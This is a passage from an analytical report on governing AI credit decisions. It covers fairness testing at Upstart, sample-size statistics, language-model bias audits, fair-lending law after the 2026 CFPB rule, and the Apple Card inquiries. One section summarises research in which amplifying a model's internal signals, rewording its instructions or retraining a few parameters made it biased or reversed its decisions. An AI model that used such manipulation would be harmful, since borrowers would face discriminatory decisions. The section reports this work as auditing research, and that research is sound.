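| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Model 2 was within the 10-point range and Model 4 was not. Upstart would have earned more in fees from either model because both would have led to more loans, but its partners would have expected less profit. The profit estimates assume the existing model's forecasts are correct, which puts any model with different forecasts at a disadvantage. They also leave out refused applicants who would have repaid. When the monitor compared only how well the models predicted default, Model 2 did as well as the existing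 model.

The monitor also tested whether the loss of accuracy would last. It trained a standard model and a fairer one on loans from before December 2018. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years, but 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019, and it did better on two of the five parts of the 2019 data. This suggests that a standard model's small advantage in development can disappear in use. The evidence is limited because the monitor had used data up to 2021 to choose the fairer model's variables, and because a single quarter of 2019 cannot show how either model would have handled Upstart's loan losses after 2021.

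Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. Instead, it asked Upstart to apply the same method to later versions. A firm that updates its model often will keep having this problem unless it searches for alternative models as part of each update.

### How much accuracy may an alternative lose?

Upstart objected to the 10-point range. It preferred to compare the two models on the same data and measure the difference directly. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the existing model's error scores on five parts of the data are 472, 486, 500, 514 and 528. The average is 500 and the standard error is about 10. A fairer model scores 5 points higher on each part, for an average of 505. This model is acceptable under the monitor's method because 505 lies within the range of 490 to 510. It is less accurate under Upstart's method because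 it does worse on every part by the same amount, which can't be chance.

Upstart had the better statistical argument. Some parts of the data are harder to predict than others, but they are harder for both models, so this variation is no reason to dismiss a consistent difference between them. The monitor's range also depends on how much testing the lender does. With 15 parts instead of five, it would shrink to about 5 points, though each point would matter just as much to the business. But the monitor was right that a difference can be real and still too small to matter. The existing model is built to do well on the chosen score, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse. Relman Colfax (2024) warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely or never adopt a fairer model, and that even an elaborate testing programme may become "window-dressing".

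A lender could combine these approaches by deciding before the search how large a loss it can tolerate, then using Upstart's direct comparison to test whether the loss is smaller. It could base the tolerance on its own practice. Some lenders accept a 5% decline in a model's accuracy score before they rebuild it, and they would struggle to argue that the same decline is unacceptable when it makes lending fairer. In the example above, a lender with a tolerance of 8 points would adopt the fairer model.

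Upstart countered that it isn't a bank and depends on money from banks and investors, who care a lot about accuracy and can take their capital elsewhere. That might justify a smaller tolerance, but hardly one of zero.

The monitorship ended in an impasse on this point, as the parties acknowledged in Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It now tests for disparities before every model update and looks for alternatives whenever a ratio is significantly below 0.90. Citing the cost, it planned to use its newest search technique on approval gaps only when the ratio was below 0.80, while the monitor wanted it used whenever the ratio was below 0.90.

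### Three measures of fairness that can conflict

Upstart also checks whether its model over-predicts default for a protected group. A model can pass this check and still approve far fewer people from that group, because the two tests measure different things. Three measures are common in lending:

- **Equal approval rates:** the lender approves the same share of each group.
- **Equal opportunity:** among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group.
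- **Calibration by group:** a forecast means the same thing for everyone. Of the applicants to whom the model gives a 10% chance of default, about 10% default in each group.

In a hypothetical example, a model gives a high or a low score to each applicant in two groups of 100. In both groups, 90% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers would repay, so the model is calibrated. Group A has 80 high scorers and group B has 40, so 80 people in group A would repay (72 high scorers and 8 low scorers) and 60 in group B would (36 high scorers and 24 low scorers).

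The lender could approve only high scorers, or it could also approve some of group B's low scorers, picked at random:

| Lender's rule | Approved, A and B | Approved among those who would repay, A and B | Repay among those approved, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers only | 80% and 40% | 90% and 60% | 90% and 90% |
| Add 40 low scorers from B | 80% and 80% | 90% and 87% | 90% and 65% |
| Add 45 low scorers from B | 80% and 85% | 90% and 90% | 90% and 64% |

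No row has equal figures in all three columns. The reason is a simple identity. Let *r* be the share of a group who would repay, *a* the share whom the lender approves, and *t* the share of would-be repayers whom it approves. Then

share of approved applicants who repay = *t* × *r* / *a*

If two groups have the same *t* and *a* but a different *r*, the result must differ. So a lender cannot equalise all three columns for groups with different repayment rates, unless it approves nobody who would repay.

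The lender therefore has to choose which measure comes first and explain why. Equal opportunity best reflects the harm from wrongful refusals because it covers only people who would have repaid. Equal approval rates are much easier to measure. Calibration protects borrowers from loans they can't repay, but a crude model can be calibrated and still give low scores to many good applicants in one group.

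American lenders generally may not use race as a variable in a credit model, so they can't set a lower cut-off for group B. They can, however, look for a model that better distinguishes applicants who will repay from those who won't. If a new variable, such as regular rent payments, identified most of the 24 good applicants among group B's low scorers, the lender could approve more of group B without making many more bad loans.

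### How long the example lender would have to test

Suppose the example lender's system approves half of the comparison group but only 42.5% of the 600 protected-group members who apply each month. The true ratio is then 0.85, and the group gets 45 fewer loans a month than it would at equal rates.

The lender wants to show that the ratio is above 0.80. It accepts a 5% chance of passing a system whose true ratio is exactly 0.80, and wants an 80% chance of passing this one. These choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of a ratio, whose variance is approximately

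(1 − *p*₁)/(*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₀)/(*n*₀*p*₀)

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the approval rates of the protected and comparison groups, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of applicants. With *N* applications in total, *n*₁ is 0.15*N* and *n*₀ is 0.85*N*, so the variance comes to about 10.2/*N*. The distance between the true ratio and the threshold is ln(0.85/0.80), or 0.0606. The lender therefore needs

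*N* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 10.2 / 0.0606² ≈ 17,000

At 4,000 a month, that takes just over four months. The system would pass if the measured ratio were at least about 0.83. The required time depends heavily on how far the true ratio is from the threshold:

| True ratio | Threshold | Applications needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 4,200 | 1 month |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 17,000 | 4 months |
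| 0.82 | 0.80 | 109,000 | 27 months |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 18,000 | 4½ months |

A system with a true ratio of 0.85 fails the monitor's 0.90 threshold no matter how long the lender tests it. Using inferred race would lengthen all of these times, because an applicant counted partly in each group provides less information about either.

The calculation also puts the burden of proof on the system, which the monitor's test did not. The monitor acted only when a gap was statistically significant, so a small sample favours the lender. If a system approved 11 of 30 protected applicants and 85 of 170 others, the ratio would be 0.73, but the gap would be only about 1.35 standard deviations, too small to be significant. Requiring significance may be reasonable for deciding when to investigate a model already in use, but it is a poor basis for giving a system more authority, because a lender could pass by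 testing very little.

### Why errors take longer to measure than approvals

Defaults are rare and, unlike approvals, take up to 12 months to appear. Suppose the lender wants to detect a default rate of 6% among protected-group borrowers when the comparison group's rate is 5%. With the same error rates as before, it needs about 3,900 loans to the protected group. At 255 loans a month, it would take 15 months to make them and another 12 months for the last ones to reach their first anniversary, which adds up to more than two years.

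Equal opportunity is even harder to measure, because the lender has no record of whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Each month it approves 255 protected applicants, of whom about 242 repay, and refuses the other 345. If 80% of those refused would have repaid, the system approves only 47% of the protected applicants who would repay, but if 40% would have, it approves 64%.

Relman Colfax had the same problem with Upstart, whose training data covered only people who had received loans. Later models can't learn from an earlier model's wrongful refusals, so a new model may repeat them and still look accurate in tests.

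One remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the system would refuse. Without some such experiment, the lender has little direct evidence about wrongful refusals. If it approved 5% of these applicants, it would make about 100 extra loans a month, 17 of them to the protected group. After a year it would have made about 200 loans to that group. After a second year it could estimate the share of the group's refused applicants who would repay, to within about 5 percentage points if the true share were 85%. The lender would lose money on some of these loans, and some borrowers would take on debts they couldn't repay, so the loans should be small.

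### What a fairer model cost a European lender

The Upstart reports withheld most accuracy figures and approval ratios. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) gives both for 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. About 15% of the applicants defaulted within 12 months. Membership in the protected group, 23% of applicants, was inferred from surnames and postcode areas.

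The study measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The study tried a different fairness remedy on each of three models. *Reweighing* changes how much each past loan counts in training, to balance outcomes between groups. *Adversarial debiasing* trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's internal data, and penalises the first model when the predictions are correct. The *reject option* changes borderline decisions after the model has made them.

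| Model | Remedy | AUC before and after | Approval-rate ratio before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reweighing | 0.734 → 0.723 | 0.67 → 0.85 |
| Gradient boosting | Adversarial debiasing | 0.783 → 0.765 | 0.61 → 0.84 |
| Neural network | Reject option | 0.792 → 0.774 | 0.58 → 0.81 |

Before any remedy, the more accurate models had wider gaps. Each remedy lowered AUC by 0.011 to 0.018, raised the ratio above 0.80 but not to 0.90, and cut the gap in equal opportunity by nearly half. A lender switching from the untreated logistic regression, the simplest model, to the debiased gradient-boosting model would have gained both accuracy and fairness.

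The ratios may be unreliable, however. Alcarva reports that the basic model approved 17.1% of applicants outside the protected group, but 69.3% of the applicants outside it who would repay. These figures can't both be right, because about 85% of all applicants repay. The ratio of 0.67 is calculated from these approval rates, so it may be wrong too. Alcarva also states that the basic model did not use the group indicator, but the indicator appears in the list of the model's coefficients.

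The study is also limited by its sample size. The test data held 4,000 applications, about 900 of them from the protected group. Even at the example lender's approval rates, a measured ratio of 0.81 in a sample that size would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.88. The study is reasonable evidence that a lender should look for improvements with little downside, but it wouldn't be enough to show that one of these models passes.

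### Language models that judge loans

Language models pose a further problem because their answers can depend on details unrelated to repayment. A lender can test for this by submitting matched pairs of applications that differ only in a detail associated with race and comparing the answers.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) did this with 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. The researchers copied each application and changed the neighbourhood to a mostly white one with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area, leaving the applicant's finances unchanged. They then asked four small open models to approve or refuse each version.

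Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the copies. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from those neighbourhoods, it cited "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the copies. An audit of approval rates alone would not have shown this difference, which matters because an applicant can do little about a refusal based on "Other" but can respond to one based on debt or income.

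Telling the models to be fair did not reliably reduce the gap. Explicitly telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood reduced its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1 points. A general instruction to comply with anti-discrimination law raised Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

These results probably overstate what a careful lender would see. The prompts stated the share of minority residents, which a lender could leave out, and contained no credit scores, so the models had less relevant information. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format that three of the models were not trained on, and did not test the larger commercial models that lenders are more likely to use. But two earlier experiments they describe, which stated applicants' race directly, also found racial differences, and one of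 them used GPT-4 Turbo, a larger commercial model.

The result of a fairness test can depend on which cue it varies. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), who work at the Bank of England but write in their own names, gave language models 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or white. They found no difference in approvals. They report the same core findings for Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the widest gaps in the neighbourhood audit. The two studies' prompts also differed in other ways, including whether they gave a credit score, but a lender that tested only names could easily miss a problem with addresses.

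Inside the researchers' main model, Gemma-3-12B, the average difference between the internal data for the two sets of names grew through almost all of the layers, even though the decisions came out equal. By amplifying this difference and adding it back at certain middle layers, the researchers could reverse nearly all of the tested decisions. The effect was much stronger in one racial direction than in the other. They could also make the model biased by rewording its instructions or by retraining fewer than 6,000 of its parameters. The artificially amplified signals don't show that the model would discriminate in normal use, but the results suggest that a lender should repeat its fairness tests after any change to the prompt or the model, even a minor one.

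A lender can run thousands of matched pairs before the system decides any real cases, which is a large practical advantage. But matched pairs cannot replace the four-month test. A model that treats identical files identically may still approve far fewer people from one group, because real applicants' files differ between groups.

### Assembling the evidence into an argument

The lender would end up with several kinds of evidence that support different claims and arrive at different times. Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025), in *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, offer a way to organise it. They borrow the *assurance case* from safety engineering, a document that connects a broad claim about a system to the evidence for it. The example lender's might look like this:

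| Part | What it does | The lender's version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | States what the lender wants to show | The system decides small loans fairly without review |
| Context | Limits where the claim applies | This version, these loan sizes, the present mix of applicants |
| Strategy | Explains how the argument is divided | Treat approvals, wrongful refusals and reasons separately |
| Property claims | State what must be true for the goal to hold | The approval-rate ratio is above 0.80; the system approves good applicants equally often in each group; it gives both groups equally specific reasons |
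| Evidence | Supports each property claim | 17,000 decisions; repayment by randomly approved applicants; matched pairs |

The lender would agree on the claims with the people affected by them before deployment, then collect evidence continuously. Some evidence can come from documents that developers already keep, such as *model cards*, which describe a model's purpose, limits and performance, and *data cards*, which do the same for a dataset. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues also suggest automating the collection so that some claims become tests that a new version passes or fails.

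The method doesn't determine whether the ratio should be 0.80 or 0.90, and a lender could complete every part of it with weak evidence. But it makes missing evidence hard to overlook. After four months, the example lender might have good support for its claim about approval rates but none for its claim about wrongful refusals, because the outcomes for the first randomly approved borrowers wouldn't be known for another eight months. The lender would also need to revise the context if it connected the system to other agents, since several agents can discriminate together even when each passes its own test.

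## Which fairness standard a lender must meet: the Earnest settlement and the 2026 change to US law

A lender whose approval-rate ratio is 0.85 may comply with the law in one American state and break it in another. The difference comes from *disparate impact*, a legal theory under which a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the lender intended. In July 2025 Massachusetts settled a case with Earnest, a student lender that had allegedly never tested its AI models for disparate impact. A year later, the main federal rule on credit discrimination stopped recognising the theory.

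### What Massachusetts alleged against Earnest

Earnest makes private student loans and refinances existing ones, and it made personal loans until 2020. The Massachusetts Attorney General announced the settlement on 10 July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. Earnest paid to end the investigation but denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The details come from the settlement agreement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Attorney General's Office.

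One allegation concerned the *cohort default rate*, a federal statistic for the average loan default rate at each college. Earnest used it to score refinancing applicants until September 2017. Suppose two applicants have the same income, debts and repayment record, but the default rate is 4% at the first applicant's college and 15% at the second's. The second applicant gets a lower score because other students from their college defaulted more often. According to the Attorney General, the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants.

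Earnest also had *knockout rules*, which refused applicants automatically. Until June 2023, one of these rules refused non-citizens without a green card (permanent residence) before anyone assessed whether they could repay. The rule had full authority to refuse applicants, though few people would call it AI.

Human judgement was part of the problem too. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model on approvals and prices, and Earnest had no written policy on exceptions and no practice of recording them. An underwriter could, for example, offer a discount to an applicant with a job at a top law firm. The Attorney General alleged that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results, and that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate refinancing decisions. A lender that trains a system on its underwriters' past decisions also risks reproducing any unfairness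 in them. The example lender's test of 300 refusals wouldn't reveal this, because it only checks whether the system agrees with the underwriters.

The Attorney General alleged that Earnest had not tested its models, or certain variables in them, for disparate impact, and had not tested its underwriters' decisions for fair-lending problems. Earnest required written certification that each new underwriting criterion complied with its fair-lending policy, but the compliance officer never received any. The Attorney General treated these failures as unfair practices in themselves, so a lender in Massachusetts may be at legal risk for not testing even if nobody has measured a disparity.

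### What Earnest has to do now

| Area | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Testing | Fair-lending tests of models and knockout rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee |
| Inventory | For each model: training algorithm, data, parameters, dates in use and test results |
| Records | Documentation of each decision, kept for four years; account data that include the inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used it, the price and any later default |
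| Governance | An oversight team with a named chair, and a way for staff to report concerns without reprisal |
| Prohibitions | No use of cohort default rate or school rank; no automatic refusal of non-citizens for lacking a green card |
| Reporting | A compliance report to the Attorney General, then annual reports for three years |

The settlement sets no minimum approval-rate ratio, significance level or sample size, so Earnest must test but also decide for itself how large a gap is too large.

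The ban on two college variables differs from the approach at Upstart, which adjusted its college data, kept using it, and let a monitor test the result. An examiner can check compliance with a ban in minutes, but a model may recover much of the banned information from other variables, and only a test of outcomes would reveal that.

### The CFPB's reading of the statute

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 banned discrimination in credit by sex and marital status, and Congress added race and other characteristics in 1976. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, referred to an "effects test", also called disparate impact. Under this test, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. This last condition is the legal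 reason for lenders to search for less discriminatory alternatives.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test, effective 21 July 2026. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

The CFPB's argument starts with the text of ECOA, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has found disparate-impact liability in laws that also refer to the consequences of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Court treated that phrase as central in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). The CFPB finds no similar phrase in ECOA. It says the old rule relied solely on legislative history, such as a 1976 Senate report that left courts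 free to look at the effects of a lender's practices.

Opponents pointed out that another section of the Fair Housing Act, on home loans, also lacks such a phrase, yet the Court held that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB replied that this section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless without disparate-impact liability, whereas ECOA has no comparable exemption. But the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption long after passing the original section, which weakens the reply.

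Opponents also argued that some ECOA violations must be unintentional, because the law's provision on punitive damages tells courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. The CFPB answered that intention comes in degrees. A simpler answer would have been that a lender can break ECOA by accidentally sending a refusal notice late, so the provision has a purpose even without disparate impact.

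Past rulings lean towards the opponents but don't settle the question. Two federal appeals courts found that ECOA covers disparate impact, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those rulings on other grounds. Two more assumed that it does without deciding. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) describes fifty years of consistent authority against the CFPB. The CFPB responds that the courts barely analysed the text of the law. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that a court analysing the text today would agree with the CFPB.

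Many commenters argued that disparate impact matters more as lenders automate, because intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The CFPB answered that lenders still may not use proxies or pretexts for discrimination, that disparate-impact liability could hold back AI models that expand credit, and that policy arguments cannot override the statute. The last point is right if the CFPB has read the statute correctly. The point about proxies is less convincing, because a machine-learning model can develop a proxy that nobody designed.

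### The lawsuits

Four plaintiffs challenged the rule on 27 May 2026 in *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB*, in the federal district court in Washington. Two are non-profits. The others are BLDS, which sells statistical analysis to lenders and others, and the software developer SolasAI, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Companies that sell this kind of analysis have a commercial interest in the result, but that doesn't affect whether their legal argument is right.

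The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, so it remains in force. Written arguments are due to finish on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the loser to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The appeal would go first to the District of Columbia Circuit, which has previously noted that ECOA lacks effects-based language.

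The plaintiffs could win without the court deciding what ECOA means. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that they also object to the CFPB's procedures and to the appointment of its acting director. If the court struck down the rule on one of those grounds alone, the regulation's old wording could return.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in Boston on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Appeals from Boston go to a different court than appeals in the first suit, so the two cases could produce conflicting rulings.

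### What lenders still have to comply with

Regulation B still prohibits intentional discrimination. A neutral criterion is unlawful if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis. This rule is much narrower than the Upstart monitor's proxy test, which did not depend on intent.

A lender that keeps a variable after learning that it works mainly as a signal of race does not necessarily intend to discriminate. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a case about state jobs, the Supreme Court distinguished knowing that a rule harms a group from adopting the rule for that reason. But if the variable barely improved the model's predictions, the lender would struggle to explain why it kept the variable, and a court might infer intent. The CFPB declined to say how much statistical evidence would be enough,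 leaving that to the courts.

The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and loans to repair or improve a home, so a small personal loan for a new roof may fall under it. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its disparate-impact regulations under the Act, but disparate-impact liability would survive through court precedent, as Kelly (2026) explains in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*. HUD has also said it will prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Borrowers can still sue on their own.

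State law is the other main source of liability. The Massachusetts Attorney General argued that using the cohort default rate violated ECOA, and therefore state law, and that it was also an unfair practice under state law regardless of ECOA. For new decisions, the CFPB's rule undermines the first argument but not the second. The rule may even lead to more testing at Earnest, because the settlement lists changes in regulatory guidance among the events that can trigger an extra test.

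New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted rules in December 2025 that set out disparate-impact liability under the state's Law Against Discrimination, including for lenders. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that they will keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026).

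### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

None of these laws requires lenders to meet a specific approval-rate ratio. The 0.80 figure comes from employment regulation. Advisers to California's employment regulator proposed it in the early 1970s, and four federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The agencies would generally treat a group's hiring rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. They could still act on a smaller gap, or disregard a larger one based on few cases. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices described the figure as no more than a rule of thumb for courts.

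The four-fifths rule has no legal force in lending, and even the old effects test in Regulation B set no numerical threshold. A lender with a ratio of 0.82 could lose a disparate-impact case if an equally good model had a smaller gap, while one with a ratio of 0.75 could win if its model met a real business need and no better alternative existed.

The rule's ratio measures the size of a gap, while a test of statistical significance assesses whether chance could easily have produced it. The table applies both to the example lender, using the Upstart monitor's cut-off of two standard deviations for significance.

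| Applications | Approved, protected group | Approved, others | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations | Below 0.80? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 23 of 60 | 170 of 340 | 0.77 | 1.7 | Yes | No |
| 4,000 | 255 of 600 | 1,700 of 3,400 | 0.85 | 3.4 | No | Yes |
| 48,000 | 3,456 of 7,200 | 20,400 of 40,800 | 0.96 | 3.1 | No | Yes |

A ratio of 0.77 could easily be due to chance in a sample of 400 applications. With a year's applications, even a gap of two percentage points is statistically significant, though few people would call a ratio of 0.96 alarming. A lender therefore needs both the ratio and a test of statistical significance.

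The ratio of approval rates can also hide a large difference in refusals. If a lender approves 96% of one group and 84% of another, the ratio is 0.875, which looks acceptable, but the lender refuses the second group four times as often (16% against 4%). A lender considering whether to let a system refuse applicants should also look at refusal rates.

### One model in several states

Suppose the example lender operates nationally and its model has a ratio of 0.85, a gap nobody intended. The lender knows of another model that predicts default about as well and has a ratio of 0.92, but it keeps using the first one.

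| Law | Does it cover the lender's small personal loans? | Could the unintended gap be unlawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B since 21 July 2026 | Yes | No |
| Fair Housing Act | Only if the loan is for buying, building, repairing or improving a home, or is secured on one | Yes |
| Massachusetts consumer protection law | Yes | Yes, on the Attorney General's reading |
| New Jersey Law Against Discrimination | Yes | Yes |

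The lender could use the fairer model only in states that recognise disparate impact. It would then have to maintain and validate two models, and explain why applicants with identical files got different decisions in different states. Using the fairer model everywhere is probably simpler, unless it is much less accurate.

The lender also has to decide whether to measure the gap nationally or state by state, because a national ratio can mislead. For example, a lender might approve 60% of applicants in one state and 40% in another, with no difference between groups in either. If 80% of the protected group lives in the state with the 40% rate and 80% of other applicants live in the state with the 60% rate, the national approval rates are 44% and 56%. The national ratio is then 0.79, although the ratio in each state is 1. A national ratio can also look good when the ratio in New Jersey is bad.

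State-level results take much longer to collect. In a state with a tenth of the lender's applications, collecting the 17,000 applications for the test would take about three and a half years instead of four months. A more practical approach is to pool the states where the lender uses the same model and rules, compare applicants within each state, and investigate any state whose results differ sharply from the rest.

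### Should a lender keep testing where federal law no longer asks for it?

A lender that operates in several states has strong legal reasons to test. Even some supporters of the CFPB's rule asked the Bureau to confirm that lenders could keep estimating the demographic effects of their policies, because other laws still impose disparate-impact liability. One anonymous commenter predicted that banks' compliance programmes would hardly change.

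The pending lawsuits strengthen this case only somewhat, because ECOA protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. But that protection doesn't cover claims under state law or the Fair Housing Act.

Lenders also have a reason to test that doesn't depend on liability. A lender that removes its underwriters loses people who might have noticed that the system was refusing good applicants from one group. If the lender finds such a pattern through testing and corrects it, it gains customers who repay.

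Besides taking staff time, testing creates evidence for a future plaintiff if the lender finds a gap and does nothing. Congress made some self-tests privileged in 1996, but the privilege generally covers tests that create new information, and only if the lender corrects likely violations. Matched pairs of invented applications might qualify, but statistics drawn from ordinary loan files don't.

The more serious objection is that a lender may discriminate by trying to avoid a disparity. The CFPB argues that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race and so to treat similar applicants differently, which it says the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause forbids. That clause restricts only governments, but ECOA's ban on intentional discrimination applies to lenders. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded the results of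 a promotion exam because too few Black and Hispanic candidates had done well. To justify discarding them, the city would have needed strong evidence that keeping them exposed it to disparate-impact liability. Under the CFPB's reading, ECOA creates no such liability, so a lender would have to rely on another law for that defence, and it is unclear whether a state law would be enough.

Opponents of the rule replied that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders balancing by race. They also argued that the number of loans isn't fixed, so approving one applicant need not mean refusing another. This second argument is a good answer to the claim that testing inevitably harms somebody, but it doesn't protect a lender that changes an applicant's result because of race.

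The risk depends on what the lender does with information about race:

| Step | Effect on an individual applicant | Likely federal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Measure approval rates by estimated race | None | Low, although the CFPB declined to give explicit assurance |
| Choose between models partly by the size of their gaps | Everyone faces the same model and cut-off | Unsettled |
| Use race in training to reduce the gap | The finished model doesn't use race, but race influenced its design | Unsettled, and probably higher |
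| Change borderline decisions or cut-offs by group | The applicant's group can change the answer | High |

The reject option in Alcarva's study would fall in the last row if it changed borderline decisions based on an applicant's group. An American lender should avoid it. It is much safer to drop a variable, such as the cohort default rate, because it adds little to the forecast. The lender then has a reason unrelated to race, and the change applies to every applicant.

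A lender that operates only in states without disparate-impact laws and makes no housing-related loans has little legal reason to continue these tests. It could still measure approval rates at modest cost, without adjusting the model. If it stopped measuring, it could truthfully say that its system met the federal standard, but it would have no evidence that the system was fair in the wider sense that applicants probably care about.

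## Whether a decision can be reconstructed: the Apple Card inquiry and the records an agent leaves

When an applicant complains about a refusal, the lender has to find out how the decision was made. The lender can question an underwriter, but if a system made the decision alone, the lender has only the system's records. Audit completeness, the share of decisions that a lender can reconstruct from records, therefore matters more as the system gains authority.

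American regulators have twice investigated the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019. New York's financial regulator found that the bank could explain its credit decisions but had not explained them well to customers. The CFPB later found that tens of thousands of disputes customers sent to Apple never reached the bank.

### What New York's regulator could reconstruct

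In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders then reported a similar gap. A customer service agent could not explain the difference to the entrepreneur, and Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, let customers appeal their terms only after six months.

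For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints. It found similar outcomes for men and women with equivalent credit characteristics, and no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. The department also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to it of discrimination. The bank could name the factors every time, such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments, and the decisions appeared to follow its credit policy. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for instance because only one had signed the mortgage.

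The regulator compared applicants with equivalent credit characteristics, so its statistical finding doesn't show whether those characteristics themselves put women at a disadvantage. The regulator acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can still perpetuate past discrimination. The Upstart monitor, by contrast, deliberately did not adjust for credit characteristics.

The individual explanations are encouraging but limited evidence that the audit records were complete. The cases came from complaints, not a random sample. Naming the factors behind a credit limit is also easier than showing that the same inputs and model version reproduce it.

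The regulator mainly criticized the bank for not giving customers the explanations it could give a regulator. The law required reasons only for refusals, so a customer with a surprisingly low limit was not entitled to any. The bank had been under pressure to meet a launch date and seemed unprepared for results that surprised people. Within days of the publicity, it raised both women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped the six-month wait, so it could evidently have reviewed decisions sooner. A lender that plans to let a system refuse loans should make sure the staff who answer complaints can read the system's records.

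### The disputes that never reached the bank

Apple designed the iPhone screens on which customers disputed a charge, and Goldman Sachs agreed to investigate the disputes. In June 2020 Apple added a second form, which some customers received as a link after they had sent their complaint. If a customer did not complete this form, Apple did not send the dispute to Goldman Sachs, and neither company investigated it or contacted the customer about it again, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Apple. This happened to tens of thousands of disputes until at least July 2021. Some customers waited a long time for refunds, and Goldman Sachs reported some customers to credit bureaus over charges that nobody had reviewed.

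The bank also mishandled disputes. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Goldman Sachs, the bank's board was told in a presentation four days before the launch that the disputes system was "not fully ready". Between August 2019 and at least December 2021, the bank sent about 145,000 dispute resolution letters late or not at all. According to the CFPB's *Apple Inc*, Apple paid a $25 million penalty, and the order against Goldman Sachs required a $45 million penalty and $19.8 million in redress. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB ended the order against Apple in September 2025.

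The CFPB did not find that either company's records were complete. But disputes could have gone missing even if both companies had kept perfect records. Suppose 10,000 customers send a complaint in one month and 1,000 of them never complete the second form:

| Where an auditor looks | What the records show | What the auditor concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 10,000 complaints, of which 1,000 are waiting for the customer | Every complaint is accounted for |
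| Goldman Sachs | 9,000 disputes, all investigated | Every dispute is resolved |
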